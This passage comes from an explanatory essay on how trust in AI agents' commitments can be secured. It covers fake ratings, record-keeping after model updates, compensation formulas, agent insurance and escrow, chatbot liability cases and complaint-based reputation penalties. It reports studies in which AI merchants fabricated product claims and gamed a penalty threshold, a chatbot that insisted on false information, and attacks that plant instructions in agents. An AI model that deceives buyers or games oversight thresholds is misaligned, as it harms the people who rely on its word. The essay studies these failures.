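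They also traced where reviewers' wallets first got their money, and flagged groups with a common source as probably coordinated. These groups included 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. The method may also flag some unrelated reviewers who happened to get their money from the same source. Without the flagged reviewers, 15.8 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base would have no ratings.

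Fake ratings undermine the system of dues. If partners make newcomers wait until they have a good record, a cheat who can buy one for a few cents can find new partners the same day. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much total credit honest agents extend to a cluster of connected names, so that adding more names doesn't raise the total.

### What an update does to an old record

An agent can keep its name and its owner and still become a different agent. Suppose the shop's agent has kept all 300 of its promises, so the supplier's best guess of its breach rate is 0.33 per cent. The shop then switches it to a new model. The supplier thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will behave as before and a 10 per cent chance that it will break 20 per cent of its promises. The expected breach rate on the next order is now

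0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.3 per cent.

A longer record would hardly help. Even if the agent had kept 300,000 promises before the update, the expected rate would still be 2.0 per cent, because the remaining doubt is about the new model. If the supplier thought the bad outcome had a 50 per cent chance, the expected rate would be just over 10 per cent, and the supplier should stop shipping despite the agent's perfect record.

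New evidence is worth much more. If the updated agent keeps its next six promises, the expected rate falls below 1 per cent, provided it treats those orders like any others. A supplier could therefore ask for a few small orders after each update before returning to large ones.

A new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces, as the steep fall in cooperation across generations of OpenAI's models shows. An operator can also change an agent's conduct by giving the same model new instructions. Partners may not hear about either kind of change. The ERC-8004 specification lets owners edit an agent's registration file at any time, and the file has no standard field for the agent's model. Ratings from before and after an update go into the same average unless a partner separates them by date.

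Operators have an incentive to use updates selectively. An operator whose agent has repeatedly broken commitments can announce that a new version fixes the problem, while an operator whose agent has a clean record can change models without telling anyone. If partners ignore old breaches after every announced update but still count old kept promises, operators can improve their agents' records just by announcing updates. An update that makes old breaches a poor guide to the agent's behavior usually makes old kept promises a poor guide too. The exception is a repair that partners can check, such as a new scheduler, which leaves the rest of the record as informative as before.

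## Which arrangements let commitments survive more breaches?

Like a lender that recovers part of a bad loan, a supplier that gets some of its money back after a breach can afford to deal with a less reliable agent. Suppose a partner recovers an amount k with probability d whenever an agent breaks a promise. A breach then costs it c − dk on average instead of c, and the break-even breach rate becomes

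q* = b / (b + c − dk).

If a partner gains 10 from each kept commitment and loses 90 from each broken one, the limit on breaches is 10 per cent when it recovers nothing. If it always recovers 50 after a breach, its loss falls to 40 and the limit doubles to 20 per cent.

| Chance of recovery | Limit if the partner recovers 50 | Limit if it recovers 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
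| 18 per cent | 11 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 14 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 20 per cent | 100 per cent |

Compensation helps surprisingly little when it is unreliable. Even with an 80 per cent chance of recovering the whole loss, commitments become worthless once agents break 36 per cent of them. This limit disappears only when full recovery is certain.

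An operator may also pass the cost of compensation on to its partners. If it pays 50 for each breach and its agent breaks 20 per cent of its promises, compensation costs an average of 10 per promise. If it raises its prices by that amount, the partner is no better off on average than without compensation.

### Proving the breach

The chance of recovery after a breach depends largely on whether the partner can prove what happened. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026) built a system that pays users automatically. An agent's provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as "this assistant will email only people on this list", and deposits a reserve. The system logs the agent's actions. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the provider doesn't hand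 over a matching log within three days, the user wins.

The researchers ran the checks on recorded test runs and caught 63.6 per cent of those that contained a violation. Changing some of the agents' software to record things like the user's permission in a standard form raised this to 79.8 per cent. Detection varied widely between tests. The system caught more than 90 per cent of successful attacks in which outsiders had planted instructions for the agent. In customer-service tasks, it caught about 18 per cent of the runs with violations before the software change and 60 per cent after it. At those rates, a payout of 50 raises the partner's limit from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent before the change or 14 per cent after it, even if the user notices every breach and files a claim.

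The checks also raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of runs without a violation, so a user who challenged every honest run would win about one claim in 14. To make this unprofitable, the bond has to be at least 8 per cent of the payout. The reserve can also run out. If it holds ten payouts and 50 copies of an agent fail on the same day, 40 users have to wait for the provider to add money, which it may never do.

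### Escrow and insurance

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. If the shop deposited its $10,000 before the supplier shipped, the supplier would run almost no risk, but the shop would lose its 30 days of credit.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that uses escrow when the client risks only the agent's fee, as when it orders a report. Escrow isn't enough when the client must also give the agent money to use, such as currency to exchange, before anyone can check the result. For those jobs, the standard adds an insurer that charges a premium, covers the client's loss, and may require collateral from the agent.

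One simulation tested insurance on 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. When the insurer charged only its expected loss, clients bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the insurer became insolvent even though it knew each job's true risk. Adding 10 per cent to the premium kept it solvent. When it doubled the premium, clients bought cover for only 13 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. An insurer that missed every sign of risk was the most popular because it gave its cover away, and it lost almost 50 times as much as the accurate one. The failure rates and the clients' behaviour were invented, so real insurers can't use these results to set their premiums.

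Insurance that the partner buys for itself doesn't raise the break-even rate in the basic formula, because a fair premium equals the insurer's average payout. It does help partners that can't afford a large loss, such as the supplier with only $10,000, whose limit was about 4 per cent. Insuring the whole invoice at a fair price would return that supplier's limit to 10 per cent. If the insurer charged a fifth more than its average payout, the limit would be about 8 per cent.

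Operators can now buy cover for their agents' errors, but it has gaps. Policies from the startup Armilla, sold through the Lloyd's market in London, pay when a chatbot performs well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. If an agent was expected to break 5 per cent of its promises and does so, the policy might not pay. A broker quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* says a general technology policy worth $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related losses. The law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of 'Silent AI'* that insurers introduced AI exclusions ahead of 2026 renewals. Armilla, which profits from those exclusions, has raised its own limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026).

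### Holding a company to its chatbot's word

A customer may not need a special arrangement if the law already makes the company pay. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, which was explained on another page of its website, excluded completed trips.

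In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no duty to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

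The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. A company might have won if it had taken more care, or if its customer had had less reason to believe the chatbot.

Both points helped the defendant in a Chinese case, described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). A general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as the chatbot had suggested. In December 2025, the court ruled that the promise didn't bind the provider, because the provider hadn't used the chatbot to express any intention to pay and the user couldn't reasonably take the chatbot's words as the provider's commitment. The court also found that the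 provider had warned users about errors and taken the usual steps to prevent them, and that the user hadn't shown any actual loss.

Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's fares on the airline's own site. The shop's purchasing agent is closer to that case, since the shop uses it to make deals. Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article protects the user if the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A supplier could then hold the shop to an ordinary order, but perhaps not to an agent's promise to pay $1 million for $10,000 of goods. The model law has no force until a country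 adopts it.

Forty-nine US states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, allows AI agents to make valid consumer purchases. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame.

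Customers may recover little even under good law. Moffatt's decision came 15 months after the flights. If only one in ten misled customers made a claim, an award of about $650 would average $65 per misled customer, and the company might find it cheaper to pay the occasional award than to fix the chatbot. Contracts can also limit the amount. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A shop that pays $200 a month could usually recover at most $2,400, however much it lost because of its agent.

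### Checking first

Companies sometimes argue that the customer should have checked what the AI said. The Canadian tribunal rejected this defence, and *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court did too in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. But checking can be worthwhile even for a partner with a right to compensation.

Suppose a check costs h and catches a share s of the promises that the agent would break, early enough for the partner to decline. If it raises no false alarms, the break-even rate is

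q* = (b − h) / [b + (1 − s)c].

With a gain of 10, a loss of 90, and a check that costs 2 and catches 80 per cent of breaches, relying on the agent is worthwhile until it breaks 8/28, or about 29 per cent, of its promises. That limit is higher than the one with certain compensation of 50. If the agent breaks fewer than about 3 per cent of its promises, the check costs more than it saves, and the partner should skip it. Checks work best on obstacles that exist when the agent makes the promise, such as a missing scheduler. They can't catch an agent that changes its plan on day 25.

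### Penalising merchants without knowing the truth

A marketplace often can't prove a breach or check every product, and it learns of false claims through complaints, some of which are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CARP, a reputation penalty designed for this situation, and tests it on AI merchants in a simulated market with real product catalogues.

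Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote a listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the product's full record didn't support it. The researchers told the merchants to list only features their products had, but under competitive pressure, their fabrication rates were still 63 to 80 per cent. Warning them that they would lose their reputation if they lied cut the rate to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the version that told merchants to win at all costs. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed above 70 per cent. All four models are now old.

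CARP starts from the complaint rate,

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise,

where H is the harm from false claims, roughly the share of buyers misled, p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied one does. Suppose half of misled buyers complain and 5 per cent of satisfied ones do. An honest seller then has a complaint rate of 5 per cent, and one that misleads a fifth of its buyers has a rate of 14 per cent.

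The marketplace ignores complaints up to a level τ, set somewhat above the false-complaint rate. In the experiments, τ was about 7.5 per cent, so the honest seller would lose nothing. Complaints above that level lower a seller's reputation by

P = a(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where r is its current reputation from 0 to 1, a is the strength of the penalty, and λ is about 3.6. If a is 1, a complaint rate of 14 per cent costs a one-star seller about 0.6 of a star and a five-star seller 1.5 stars. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers are assumed to scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each of their lies draws fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues chose the size of this effect and didn't measure it. A seller's reputation recovers gradually, but it sells less in the meantime.

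The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection step, SPARC, which sends a merchant a note after its rating falls. The note says that the merchant's last change is hurting its sales and that the merchant should reverse it. It doesn't mention honesty. To separate the effect of the note's content from the effect of its timing, they sent other merchants a neutral note at the same moments.

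Fabrication hardly fell when merchants faced the penalty and received the neutral note. When they faced the penalty and received a version of SPARC that kept reminding them of the lesson, it fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones, compared with merchants that had the neutral note and no penalty. Without the lasting reminder, merchants started fabricating again when their ratings recovered.

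Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But SPARC includes an instruction to undo the last change and the neutral note doesn't, so some merchants may have just followed the instruction. A marketplace would also need the merchants' operators to install SPARC. They have some reason to, since low ratings reduce their sales.

CARP could still protect buyers from merchants that go on lying, because those merchants sell less. For all four models, it gave better combined results for buyers and honest sellers than any other penalty tested. However, every merchant in that comparison had SPARC, so the result doesn't show how well CARP would work without it.

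### Honest sellers and careful liars

A penalty harsh enough to deter liars can easily ruin honest sellers that get a few mistaken complaints. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 89 per cent when the researchers removed the forgiven band, and 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty.

The band protects small sellers less well than large ones. If 5 per cent of sales draw mistaken complaints, an honest seller with 20 sales has about a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least two, enough to put it above the 7.5 per cent limit. Requiring a minimum number of complaints before the limit applies, as eBay and Visa do, would reduce this risk but give a dishonest newcomer longer to cheat.

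Sellers could exploit a forgiven band by lying right up to its edge. Yang and colleagues told AI merchants to do this, but the merchants misjudged the limit, fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of their added claims, and their ratings collapsed. They still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. A perfectly calculating liar would have misled about 2 per cent without any penalty, or about 9 per cent if only 30 per cent of misled buyers complained. The mechanism stops working if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

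CARP's higher penalty for trusted sellers doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to complaints above the band. If half of misled buyers complain, as in the example, a seller can mislead about 6 per cent of its buyers without a penalty. If a five-star reputation cuts the chance that a misled buyer complains to 11 per cent, as a λ of 3.6 implies, that seller can mislead about 40 per cent. A marketplace that relies on low complaint rates to judge its best sellers therefore needs to inspect some of their products itself. Forgiving breaches at random, as in the repeated game discussed earlier, would at least give sellers no fixed threshold to stay just under.

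### Paying to break a promise

Compensation can protect the supplier from a loss without deterring the shop from breaking its commitment. If a court always awards the supplier its $9,000 cost, the supplier makes no profit and the shop still gains $1,000 by not paying the $10,000 invoice. An award of $10,000 removes that gain, but only if the supplier always wins. If the supplier can prove 63.6 per cent of breaches, the award has to be about $15,700 to remove the shop's average gain, or about $12,500 if it can prove 79.8 per cent.

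Awards that large give the supplier a reason to hope for a breach. At the higher award, it would earn $6,700 from a breach it could prove, compared with $1,000 from a paid order. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues expect some users to trick agents into violations to collect the payout, and argue that agents should be able to resist these attempts. Another solution is to pay the supplier only what it lost and collect the rest of the award as a fine.

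Paying to get out of a promise can suit both sides. If the shop pays the $10,000 on day 45 instead of day 30 and adds $500, the supplier may be happy. But the commitment then means "$10,000 by day 30, or $10,500 later", and a supplier that needs the cash on day 30 to pay its staff can't rely on it.

Insurance weakens the operator's incentive further, because the insurer pays for the breach. Insurers can counter this by charging more to cover unreliable agents. AIUC, a startup described by Fortune (2025), has independent auditors try to make an agent fail, and bases the price of cover on how safe the agent is. Requiring collateral also leaves part of the loss with the operator. In the simulation by Hua, Peng and colleagues, offering insurance with collateral requirements reduced failures by 12 to 23 per cent, because some risky jobs never went ahead. But the simulation drew each job's failure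 rate at random, regardless of whether the client had cover, so it can't show whether insured operators would become careless.
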